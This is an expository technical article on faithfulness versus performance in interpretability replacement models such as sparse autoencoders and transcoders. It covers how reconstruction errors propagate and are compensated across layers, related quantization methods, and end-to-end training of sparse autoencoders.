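# Faithfulness versus performance in replacement models for interpreting neural networks

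## What a replacement model is and what is asked of it

A replacement model is a copy of a trained neural network in which researchers have swapped some parts for approximations that are easier to interpret. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms that neural networks learn. Researchers trace a computation through the copy and treat what they find as a hypothesis about the original.

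The approximations make errors that carry into later parts of the copy. Training the later parts to cancel these errors brings the copy's final answers closer to the original's. If each part is instead trained only to imitate the part it replaces, the errors stay uncorrected and the final answers match less closely. The choice between these training targets is the problem of faithfulness versus performance.

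### The network and its neurons

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token's vector at a time. Neither of them overwrites the vector. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer, for one token, roughly as

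$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_h \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}),$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads, the parallel units of the attention sublayer. (Each head also takes in the vectors of earlier tokens, which the shorthand leaves out.) Because every sublayer only adds, the vector at any depth is the token's starting vector plus the output of every sublayer so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer the network converts it into a probability for every possible next token.

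An MLP consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the output. Many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for an explanation even though they are the obvious choice. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) adopts the usual account, called superposition, that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

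*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives about the smallest possible example of two features sharing a neuron. Let two features $f_1$ and $f_2$ each be 0 or 1, and store both in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A value of 1 means that the first feature is present, and a value of −1 means that the second is. The reading fails only when both are present, because they cancel to 0, which is also the value when neither is present. If each feature occurs independently on one input in a hundred, both occur together on one input in ten thousand. Sharing a neuron therefore causes few errors when features are rare, but it makes the neuron harder to interpret.

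### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector from one place in the network and rewrites it as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the activation has dimensions. Researchers call the entries features, and a good feature is active on one recognisable kind of input.

An SAE gives a readable list of what a vector contains, but it does not describe how the MLP gets from its input to its output, because the path between two SAE features still runs through the original neurons and their nonlinear functions. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames just before an MLP. An experiment on one sentence may show that this feature activates some feature after the MLP, but not whether it does so in other sentences or whether English surnames would have had the same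 effect.

They therefore trained transcoders. A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active layer that predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Row $i$ of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ fixes what feature $i$ responds to, $z_i$ is how active it is, and column $i$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the vector it contributes to the output. Training minimises

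$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z(x) \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared error. The second pushes most activations to zero, and $\lambda_1$ controls the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity. An SAE can have the same form, but its training target is its own input.

The change of target makes links between features simple to calculate. An active feature's direct contribution to a feature in a later transcoder is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same on every input. Dunefsky and colleagues could identify one feature in the first MLP of the small language model GPT-2 from its weights alone, because the tokens that activated it most strongly were fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". Transcoder features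 were also about as readable as SAE features. In a blind comparison on another small model, the researchers could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

A transcoder whose features write only to the output of the one MLP it replaces is a per-layer transcoder (PLT). Since many concepts persist in the residual stream over several layers, a set of PLTs tends to learn the same concept again at each of them. Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, instead used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $a^{\ell'}$ for the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

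$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

Training fits all the layers jointly, minimizing the sum of their squared errors plus a sparsity penalty. One CLT feature can replace a whole chain of PLT features, which makes the resulting diagrams much shorter. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that the CLT has a different causal structure from the original network.

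With a transcoder for every MLP, a researcher can run the whole replacement model. Attention works as before, but the model adds the transcoders' estimate of each MLP's output to the residual stream instead of the output itself.

Whether transcoders improve on plain neurons is less clear than it once seemed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are essentially neurons. One of its tests uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input. In the late layers of three of Google's Gemma 3 models, the transcoders' Jacobians matched the original MLP's less closely than the neurons' Jacobians did, with cosine similarity 0.1 to 0.2 lower. Ameisen and colleagues expect that researchers could get useful results from raw neurons too.

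### Measuring the copy

The reconstruction error of a replaced part is the difference between its output and what the original part would have output. To compare layers, researchers divide the average squared error by the variance of the original activations, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). FVU is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a replacement that always returns the average activation. It weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, but variance is a poor guide to importance. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues review, the component of a concept's vector to which the model's output was most sensitive held only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping that component for the matching one from another concept brought the other concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when researchers swapped the rest of the vector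 instead. The model is proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no replication. If the result holds up, a replacement with an FVU of 0.07 could be missing most of what affects the model's output.

Two other measures look at the end of the network. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the original's next-token probabilities $P$ with the replacement's $Q$:

$$D(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)} .$$

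The KL divergence between the original's and the replacement's next-token probabilities is 0 when they agree on every token. Cross-entropy (CE) degradation, written δ, is the rise in next-token loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next. CE degradation does not depend on how a model divides the remaining probability. Suppose the original gives the correct token 0.5 and two wrong ones 0.4 and 0.1, and the replacement gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Then δ is 0 while the KL divergence is about 0.42. Neither measure depends on what happens inside the network, and both are averages, so failures on rare inputs barely change them. Both also depend on whether one layer or all of them have replacements, and on whether each replacement reads the original's residual stream or one that earlier replacements have already altered.

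A small δ can correspond to a large difference in training compute. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained a four-layer language model to a loss of 2.71. It had reached 2.84 after about 27% of its training compute, so a replacement with a δ of 0.13 performs about as well as the model did roughly a quarter of the way through training.

The last common measure, L0, is the average number of features or components active on a token. A lower L0 is easier to read, other things being equal, but L0 doesn't account for the size of each item. A CLT feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to, while a PLT feature has just one, so Bushnaq and colleagues compare methods under three different counts. A low L0 also doesn't mean that the features are the ones the network uses. Suppose a network has one direction for "animal" and another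 for "dog". On the word "dog", a dictionary could activate a feature for each, or it could let the dog feature write both directions and leave the animal feature inactive. The output is identical, but the second option lowers L0 from 2 to 1, so training for sparsity favours an animal feature that fails to activate on "dog". Shi and colleagues call this absorption and give a proof that the sparsity penalty rewards it in a simple case.

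### Same outputs, same activations, same mechanism

A replacement model can match the original model in its outputs, its internal activations, or the mechanism that computes them. Exactly equal activations guarantee equal outputs, since the final state of the residual stream determines the prediction. The converse is not true, because two networks can reach the same prediction through quite different internal states.

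A replacement can also match the original's activations while computing them differently. For example, if part of a model squares its input, and that input is always 0 or 1 in the training data, a replacement that copies the input has no reconstruction error. But for an input of 1.1, the original returns 1.21 and the replacement returns 1.1. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT with zero error on the training distribution might likewise have learned a fundamentally different function, and could then be badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

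Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, draws a comparison to sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same sorted list by different routes. Olah adds that two sorting programs forced to have the same memory contents after every step would probably have to be the same algorithm. This is the best argument for training on activations. Each transcoder has to match the original's values after a single nonlinear step, which limits the room for a different mechanism but doesn't eliminate it. Olah regards the move from SAEs to transcoders as riskier than researchers noticed at the time. A transcoder with readable features can be wrong about how the network works, whereas an SAE with equally readable features that explain the activations is at worst an awkward description of them.

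An explanation drawn from a replacement model is first an explanation of the replacement, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out. The standard safeguard is to test the explanation on the original model. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the replacement model suggested an intermediate step, "Texas". They then altered that step in the original model, and its answer changed to "Sacramento", the capital of a different state. This check was partly independent of the replacement, because the features came from the transcoder but the effect was observed in the original.

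### Three definitions of mechanistic faithfulness

Researchers broadly agree that a replacement model is mechanistically faithful if it computes its results by the same steps as the original model, but they have turned this definition into at least three different requirements.

Ameisen and colleagues define faithfulness as whether a disturbance in the replacement has the same downstream effects as the corresponding disturbance in the original. They start from a version of the replacement that agrees exactly with the original on one prompt, with attention patterns frozen in both. They then alter the residual stream at one token, for instance in a random direction or by changing an earlier feature. At each later layer, they subtract the undisturbed activations to isolate the effect of the disturbance, then compare the effects in the two models by direction and size. Agreement is a matter of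 degree, and in their tests it faded over successive layers. It also depends on which disturbances one tries, so the replacement in the squaring example would pass if the input never moved away from 0 and 1.

Bushnaq and colleagues split the network's own weights into components that add up to the original weights. On a given input, some components are important and the rest should be dispensable. The method requires *every* subset of components that includes the important ones to reproduce the output. More precisely, each component $c$ gets an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1, and a researcher may scale the component by any factor from $g_c$ to 1. The KL divergence from the original's output should stay small for every permitted combination of factors. Twenty dispensable components give over a million such subsets, not counting partial removals.

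Bushnaq and colleagues explain why it is not enough to remove all the dispensable components at once, which would be a far easier test. If two components push the output in opposite directions and cancel, removing both changes nothing, so the easier test may count both as unimportant. Removing only one shifts the output, so the stricter test counts both as important. The stricter test does not by itself guarantee a useful explanation, because the whole network treated as a single component would pass. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also require components to be simple and few of them to be important on any one input.

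*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* judges faithfulness by the pathway of the computation. If the original model computes B from A and then C from B, a faithful replacement must do the same. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can instead compute both B and C directly from A. It gives the same values for B and C but leaves out the step from B to C, which the researcher wanted to find.

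The same replacement can meet one of these requirements and fail another. The shortcut from A to C fails the pathway requirement. It also fails the perturbation test if B is disturbed, because C then changes in the original but not in the replacement, but it may pass if only A is disturbed. A replacement with the right chain of steps but the wrong strengths meets the pathway requirement and fails on the size of the effects. The subset test does not carry over directly to either case, because a transcoder's features are not pieces of the original weights, and removing one has no exact counterpart in the original network.

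The definitions agree about compensation, in which one replaced part learns to cancel the errors of another. A compensating part does work that no part of the original does, so it adds a step to the pathway. It also responds to typical errors in the stream differently from the original, and a suitable disturbance can reveal this difference. Like the pair of cancelling components, it helps only while the errors it cancels are present.

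Compensation nevertheless improves the score. Bushnaq and colleagues compared transcoders with their own method, VPD, which splits up the original weights. The best transcoders, tested under the conditions they had trained for, came closer to the original's performance than VPD did. The researchers consider this natural, because a replacement tuned to one particular pattern of errors will beat one that has learned no such compensation. They call the gap "the expected cost of faithfulness". But transcoders and VPD also differ in other ways, so the size of the gap alone does not show how much of it is due to faithfulness.

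## How errors spread through the layers and how a later layer can cancel them

Whether a replacement layer can learn to cancel errors depends on how researchers run the copy during training, because this determines what each replacement reads and whether the stream it writes to already contains other replacements' errors. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish three protocols.

In the single-layer protocol, a researcher replaces one MLP and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The replacement receives the same input the original MLP would have, because nothing before it has changed. Its error enters the residual stream, and the original model's later layers process it. The researcher repeats this for each layer and averages the results.

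In the clean-input protocol, the researcher replaces all the chosen MLPs in a copy of the model at once, but gives each replacement the input its MLP received from the original model's residual stream. This requires running the original first and storing those inputs, so the copy can't run by itself. The replacements' outputs go into the copy's own residual stream, so their errors add up on the way to the final prediction, but no replacement receives another's errors as input.

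In the error-propagating protocol, the researcher again replaces all the chosen MLPs, but each replacement reads the copy's own stream, including earlier replacements' errors, so the copy runs without the original. Ameisen and colleagues ran their replacement model this way, although they had trained its transcoders only on the original's activations. They tested their largest CLT for an 18-layer model on prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The copy's most likely next token matched the original's on half of these prompts.

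Bushnaq and colleagues note that a replacement that copied every MLP exactly would score about the same under all three protocols. The scores differ when the replacement is imperfect.

### A two-layer example

The example is an illustration, not a published result, and it leaves out attention, normalisation and nonlinear functions. The stream starts at $x$. Layer 1 adds its input to the stream, giving $2x$, and layer 2 adds half of its input, giving $3x$. The imperfect replacement for layer 1 adds only $0.8x$, so the copy's stream is $1.8x$ when it reaches layer 2.

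A faithful replacement of layer 2 has slope 0.5, like the original. But to bring the copy's output to $3x$, the replacement has to add $1.2x$, which is the $x$ that the original layer 2 adds plus the $0.2x$ missing from layer 1. Training on the final output therefore gives it a slope of $1.2/2 = 0.6$ if it reads the clean input $2x$, or $1.2/1.8 = 2/3$ if it reads the altered stream $1.8x$. The table shows the output for each slope. In the single-layer column, layer 2 is the only replaced layer.

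| Replacement of layer 2 | Single-layer | Clean-input | Error-propagating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful (slope 0.5) | $3x$ | $2.8x$ | $2.7x$ |
| Trained on clean inputs (slope 0.6) | $3.2x$ | $3x$ | $2.88x$ |
| Trained on propagated errors (slope 2/3) | $3.33x$ | $3.13x$ | $3x$ |

The faithful slope is the best of the three in the single-layer column and the worst in both the error-propagating and clean-input columns. In the clean-input column, it loses by $0.2x$ to the slope trained for that protocol and by less to the remaining slope. So a researcher who selects replacements by their score in either joint protocol will reject the one that describes layer 2 correctly.

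Both compensating slopes describe layer 2 inaccurately. If the stream entering layer 2 rises by 1, the original layer adds 0.5 more, while the two compensating replacements add 0.6 and 0.67. They also compensate in layer 2 for the missing $0.2x$, which comes from layer 1 in the original. If someone repaired the replacement of layer 1, the output of the copy with the faithful slope would improve from $2.7x$ to the correct $3x$, but the output of the copy with slope 2/3 would go from $3x$ to $3.33x$.

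The faithful row also varies, from $3x$ to $2.7x$, even though its layer 2 is exact. A difference between protocols therefore isn't enough to show compensation, because an error in another layer can also cause it.

### How an error grows

The gap between $2.8x$ and $2.7x$ in the faithful row comes from layer 2's response to the error. The shortfall stays at $0.2x$ under the clean-input protocol, because layer 2 reads the stored input. Under the error-propagating protocol, layer 2 reads a stream that is $0.2x$ short, so it adds $0.1x$ too little and the total shortfall becomes $0.3x$. In a deep network this happens at every later layer, and each replacement adds its own error.

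A low error at each layer therefore doesn't guarantee a good copy. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders for 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell]. Their squared errors were 0.001 to 0.011 of the variance for the transcoders that process text and 0.04 to 0.30 for those that process images. The paper also tested the whole copy on 512 prompts, because small errors can compound over 16 layers and four rounds of image refinement and substantially change the picture.

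Errors can grow severely when several layers are replaced at once. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) inserted several SAEs together into the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The next-token loss was 3.55 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) with three SAEs and almost 10 with five, which is worse than guessing from the overall frequency of each token. The same number of transcoders would probably increase the loss less, because a transcoder replaces only what one MLP adds to the residual stream, while these SAEs rewrite the whole stream.

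Normalisation limits the error somewhat. Current transformers rescale the stream to a standard size before it enters each sublayer. *LoaQ* (Lin and Wan, 2025) measured the error in a copy of Llama 3.2 1B with its weights rounded to 3 bits. The squared error kept accumulating with depth in the raw stream, but after rescaling it stopped growing beyond a certain point. Similarly, the faithful copy in the two-layer example is 10% short both before layer 2 ($1.8x$ against $2x$) and after it. If $x$ were the entire stream, rescaling would remove this shortfall completely. More realistically, $x$ is one direction among many, so the other directions determine the overall size and most of the shortfall remains.

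### The best linear correction

The same arithmetic applies to any linear layer. The derivation below is also an illustration, but it matches a formula from work on model compression.

Let $r$ be the stream that the original layer reads, as a column of numbers. The layer adds $Wr$, so the stream becomes $(W+I)r$, where the identity matrix $I$ stands for the part that passes straight through. In the copy, the layer reads $\hat r = r + e$, where $e$ is the error inherited from earlier replacements. A replacement with weights $V$ turns the stream into $(V+I)\hat r$. The difference between the two results is

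$$(V+I)\hat r - (W+I)r = (V-W)\,\hat r + (W+I)\,e .$$

The last term is the inherited error after a faithful layer has acted on it. If $V = W$, that term is all that remains. Any other choice of $V$ adds a linear function of $\hat r$, which training can use to cancel as much of the last term as possible. This is an ordinary least-squares regression. With

$$C = \mathbb{E}[e\,\hat r^{\top}], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}],$$

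the averages of the products of their entries over the training data, and with $S$ invertible, the best weights are

$$V^{*} = W - (W+I)\,C\,S^{-1}.$$

Applying $CS^{-1}$ to the altered stream gives the best linear estimate of the error. Multiplying this estimate by $W+I$ gives the estimated error at the layer's output, which the minus sign subtracts.

The squared-error price of keeping the faithful weights is the mean squared size of the part that $V^*$ would have removed:

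$$\mathbb{E}\lVert (W+I)\,C\,S^{-1}\hat r \rVert^2 = \lVert (W+I)\,C\,S^{-1/2} \rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the two-layer example, take $x$ to have mean square 1. Then $r = 2x$ and $e = -0.2x$, so $C = -0.36$ and $S = 3.24$. The formula gives $V^* = 0.5 + 1.5 \times 0.36/3.24 = 2/3$, as in the table, and the price is $(1.5 \times 0.36)^2/3.24 = 0.09$, the square of the $0.3x$ shortfall.

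Under the clean-input protocol, the replacement reads $r$ and the inherited error bypasses the layer. The factor $W+I$ then drops out, leaving $V^{*} = W - \mathbb{E}[e\,r^{\top}]\,\mathbb{E}[r\,r^{\top}]^{-1}$. In the example, this is $0.5 + 0.4/4 = 0.6$, and the performance lost by being faithful falls to 0.04.

When $C = 0$, that is, when the reconstruction error is uncorrelated with the stream, the best linear layer is the faithful one, so faithfulness doesn't reduce performance. This holds however large the error is. The incentive to compensate depends on how much of the error a later layer can predict from what it reads, not on the error's size alone.

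$W$ is a fixed property of the original network, but $C$ and $S$ depend on the text. A compensating layer is therefore fitted to the errors that earlier replacements typically make on its training data. Its correction may be wrong on other text, where those replacements make different errors.

Real replacement layers are nonlinear, so they can also cancel errors that depend nonlinearly on the stream. At most, a layer can cancel the average error for each state of the stream. But a transcoder with a few dozen active features can't carry out every linear map, so it may cancel less than the formula allows.

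### Which errors a later layer can predict

A well-fitted transcoder removes one source of correlation by itself. The squared-error term that Dunefsky and colleagues use compares the MLP's output $y$ with $\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$, leaving out the constant. Hold the feature activations $z$ fixed and choose the decoder that minimises the squared error. At the minimum the derivative with respect to $W_{\text{dec}}$ is zero, which means

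$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat y - y)\,z^{\top}] = 0 .$$

The error is uncorrelated with each feature's activation, because otherwise changing that feature's decoder vector would reduce the error further. Since $\hat y$ is a weighted sum of the activations, the error is uncorrelated with $\hat y$ too. A later linear layer therefore can't predict the error from the transcoder's output and has to use the rest of the residual stream.

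The replacement in the two-layer example violates this condition. Its error, $-0.2x$, is proportional to its output, $0.8x$, and a least-squares decoder would have scaled the output up to $x$. But a fitted transcoder can also leave a predictable error. Suppose that layer 1 should write $a + 0.2b$ into some direction of the stream, where $a$ and $b$ are independent with mean zero. The sparse replacement has a feature for $a$ but none for $b$, so it writes only $a$. The error, $-0.2b$, is uncorrelated with this output, so the decoder can't be improved. But $b$ is still in the stream, where the original MLP read it, so a later layer can read it too and add the missing $0.2b$.

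By the same reasoning, a CLT should leave less for later layers to use than a set of PLTs would. It estimates an MLP's output from the features of all the layers up to that one, so a least-squares fit makes the error uncorrelated with all of those features. For the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, the error is only approximately uncorrelated with them, because the sparsity penalty grows with the length of the decoder vectors and makes them shorter than a least-squares fit would.

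The clearest evidence on how predictable the errors are in practice comes from SAEs. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, collected about 247,000 activations from each of several language models. They fitted a linear map from the activation to the SAE's error on 150,000 of them and tested it on the rest. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, with lower figures for wider and less sparse SAEs. The SAEs' outputs were also about 10% shorter than the activations. This is only weak evidence of the shrinkage in the $0.8x$ example, because an error uncorrelated with the output also makes the output shorter than the target. By Pythagoras, such an error needs only 19% of the activation's squared length to cause a 10% shortfall. Engels and colleagues found that the map did more than correct for length, because its prediction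 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation.

The predictable part of the error affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues restored either the predictable or the unpredictable part, next-token loss recovered roughly in proportion to the size of the part restored.

These percentages don't apply directly to later layers, because Engels and colleagues predicted the error from the original activation, which an SAE in the residual stream overwrites. They also tried predicting one SAE's error from the outputs of SAEs on the neighbouring parts that feed into it, which is closer to what a copy made only of reconstructions would contain. Those outputs explained 6 to 10% of the error. A transcoder leaves its own input in the stream, so its errors may be easier to predict in later layers, but they did not test transcoders.

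Chen and colleagues measured how much later layers can compensate for an SAE's errors. They froze an SAE in one of Google's Gemma 2 models and trained small additions to the weights of the layers after it, to bring the final token probabilities closer to the original model's. This closed between 30% and 55% of the gap in next-token loss, and an addition to the next layer alone gave much of the benefit. With three SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B, applying the same method to all the layers reduced the loss from 3.55 to 2.45 nats. The compensation can be observed directly in these experiments because the later layers are the original model's own and their weights have changed.

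Part of such a gain can come from changing which errors remain. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) added a small linear correction to the output of a finished SAE and obtained roughly 60% of the loss improvement that came from retraining the SAE. If the decoder was already a least-squares fit, no linear function of its output could have reduced the squared error. The correction could still lower the next-token loss by increasing the error in directions that hardly affect the prediction and reducing it in directions that matter more.

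### The same correction in compressed models

The formula for $V^*$ has a close parallel in quantization, which stores a network's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Rounding makes every layer slightly wrong, and the errors carry into later layers. Engineers who compress models have no reason to keep later layers from compensating for earlier errors, since they want a smaller model that works and don't plan to interpret it.

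*GPTAQ* (2025) and *Quantization Error Propagation* (2025) both adjust a layer's weights before rounding so that its output on the altered input matches the original layer's output on the original input. In the notation above, the adjusted weights are $W - W C S^{-1}$. This differs from $V^*$ only in having $W$ in place of $W+I$, because the adjustment corrects the layer's own output but not the error that bypasses the layer along the residual stream. Lin and Wan add the missing term. If the layer reads the stream directly, their adjustment is exactly $V^*$, apart from the rounding that follows.

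In the two-layer example, the adjustment without the extra term gives layer 2 a slope of $5/9$, or about 0.56. Layer 2 then adds exactly $x$, as in the original, and the copy ends at $2.8x$. So a replacement can match the original activations at its own layer and still compensate for earlier errors if it reads an altered stream but its target is the clean output. To recover the slope of 0.5, the target has to be what the original layer would output from the *altered* stream.

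Lin and Wan rounded the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to 2 bits and measured a perplexity (the exponential of the average next-token loss) of 6,875 without any correction for inherited error, 1,269 with GPTAQ's correction and 214 with their own. Their method also accounts for normalisation, so the extra term doesn't explain the whole difference. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the two corrections performed about equally well. When Lin and Wan varied the strength of the correction to the layer's own output, about half strength worked best, and they report that GPTAQ's correction at full strength does worse than none.

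Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help*, gives one reason why compensation can increase the error. Let $a$ be the part of the inherited error that a linear correction can remove and $b$ the new error that the layer adds, both measured at the layer's output. Without correction the total error is $a+b$, and full correction leaves $b$. Correction therefore helps only if $\lVert b\rVert < \lVert a+b\rVert$, and it does harm when the two errors would otherwise have largely cancelled. In the two-layer example, suppose that the faithful replacement of layer 2 also added $0.3x$ too much. The copy would reach $3x$ by luck, and correcting for layer 1's error would push it to $3.3x$. Guo uses a case of this kind, with two layers of one weight each, to refute a published guarantee that compensation never increases the output error.

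For linear networks Guo proves that compensation cannot increase the mean squared output error if each layer's rounding error averages zero whatever happened earlier and has a spread that the correction doesn't affect. In a network of two single weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, without a residual stream, with independent rounding errors of variance $\sigma^2$ and a correction of strength $\alpha$ at the second layer, the mean squared error is

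$$x^2\sigma^2\left[(1-\alpha)^2 W_2^2 + W_1^2 + \sigma^2\right].$$

Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 removes the first layer's error and does not change the second layer's. The guarantee fails for networks with ReLU neurons, partly because a linear correction can shift an error from inputs where a neuron is inactive and the error has no effect to inputs where the neuron is active.

Transcoder errors are systematic, so they don't meet Guo's conditions either, though training can adjust $a$ and $b$ together, which rounding can't. Guo's experiments on two 8-billion-parameter models also support the concern about new text. Half-strength compensation did better than no compensation in every test, but strengths chosen because they lowered the whole network's loss on one set of text did not reliably lower it on another.

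### Unfamiliar inputs

A copy can also perform badly under the error-propagating protocol because a replacement receives inputs of a kind it was not trained on. This can happen even if no later layer compensates for earlier errors, although the results look similar.

The two-layer example, again as an illustration, can include a spare coordinate in the stream that is always zero in the original model. The imperfect replacement of layer 1 sets it to $0.2x$. The replacement of layer 2 with slope 0.6 was trained on clean inputs, where the spare coordinate was always zero, so its weight on that coordinate never affected the result and could be anything. If the weight is −5, layer 2 adds $0.6 \times 1.8x - 5 \times 0.2x = 0.08x$, and the copy's output falls from $2.88x$ to $1.88x$. This loss of $x$ comes from the stray weight and is unrelated to compensation. A replacement with the faithful slope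 of 0.5 and the same stray weight would output the correct $3x$ in the single-layer protocol but $1.7x$ in the error-propagating one.

Clean training data can't fix this because they contain no information about how the original layer responds to the spare coordinate. Researchers could supply that information by running the original layer on altered streams and training the replacement to copy its responses. This training would also favour the slope of 0.5.

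Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that running their replacement model gives the transcoders "off-distribution" inputs. *ReSAE* (2026) describes the same problem for SAEs inserted at several layers and changes the input to the later ones. It fits a linear prediction of each chosen layer's activations from those of the previous chosen layer, then trains the SAE only on what the prediction misses. When the model runs with the SAEs inserted, the prediction is based on the previous layer's reconstruction. If an earlier error reaches the later layer mainly through this linear relationship, subtracting the prediction removes the error from the SAE's input, leaving that input much like the training data. The error still carries forward in the prediction, so the SAE doesn't have to learn to cancel it.

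The two causes can also interact. A layer 2 trained on propagated errors always receives $0.2x$ in the spare coordinate, so it could learn to ignore the main stream and add 6 times the spare coordinate. That gives $1.8x + 1.2x = 3x$, a perfect score, but the correction relies on a signal that exists only because layer 1 is wrong. On a clean input the spare coordinate is zero, so the layer adds nothing, leaving $2x$ in the single-layer protocol.

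Bushnaq and colleagues found that transcoders trained on the model's final output did much worse when tested under a different joint protocol from the one used in training. Either unfamiliar input or errors that no longer cancel could explain that result. A cleaner comparison is to train one set of replacements in the single-layer protocol and another in the clean-input protocol, then test both in the single-layer protocol. Both sets receive the kind of input they were trained on, so unfamiliar input can't explain a difference between them. Only the clean-input set had other replacements' errors to cancel during training. In the example, the single-layer set gives $3x$ and the clean-input set gives $3.2x$, whatever their weights on the spare coordinate.

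## Training the replacement on the model's output

In local training, a replaced part learns to match the original activations at its own layer, so later parts have no errors to cancel. But squared error favours directions of high variance, which the network may not use. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argued in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that this leads SAEs to learn the wrong features. An SAE would find the true features if the activations came from a small, fixed set of them. In practice, larger SAEs keep splitting features into narrower ones, and in the limit a dictionary could hold one entry for every data point. An SAE of limited size therefore has to leave something out, and training on squared error does not push it to leave out what the network doesn't use.

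Braun and colleagues found an example before layer 10 of GPT-2 small (counting from zero). The direction of greatest variance in the activations there mostly separates the first token of a text from the others. When they replaced the component along this direction at later tokens with one from another text, the output changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any other of the 30 directions of greatest variance. A locally trained SAE nevertheless had 593 features in a cluster pointing away from this direction, while an SAE trained mainly on the model's output had 2. The cluster was under 2% of the local SAE's features, so it explains only a little of the difference in performance between the two SAEs.

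### Three training targets

Braun and colleagues compared three losses for an SAE that replaces the residual stream at layer $l$ of a frozen model with $L$ layers. Let $a^{(l)}$ be the original stream, $\hat a^{(l)}$ the SAE's output and $z$ its feature activations. The model continues from $\hat a^{(l)}$, which gives altered streams $\hat a^{(k)}$ at later layers and an altered output distribution $\hat y$ in place of $y$. The losses are

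$$L_{\text{local}} = \lVert a^{(l)} - \hat a^{(l)} \rVert_2^2 + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

$$L_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \text{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat a^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2 .$$

The coefficient $\phi$ controls sparsity. The end-to-end loss (e2e) drops the reconstruction term. The version with downstream terms (e2e+ds) adds reconstruction back, but only at the layers after the SAE, weighted by $\beta$. In all three cases, training changes only the SAE.

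They trained SAEs of each kind on about 410 million tokens of web text, starting from 46,080 features. The table describes three SAEs before layer 6 of GPT-2 small, chosen for their similar CE degradation (δ). Live features are those that fired at least once in 500,000 tokens. The last column gives the average length of the SAE's output relative to the original activation, excluding the first token of each text.

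| Training target | δ | L0 | Live features | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.145 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.92 |
| End-to-end | 0.144 | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.31 |
| End-to-end + downstream | 0.125 | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.56 |

The end-to-end SAE needed only about 40% as many active features as the local SAE for the same δ. At any given L0 between 50 and 300, both kinds of output-trained SAE had less than 45% of the local SAE's δ. Giving the local SAE a larger dictionary or twice the data did not noticeably narrow the gap. Output training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training. Automated interpretability scores for the e2e+ds and local SAEs did not differ at similar L0.

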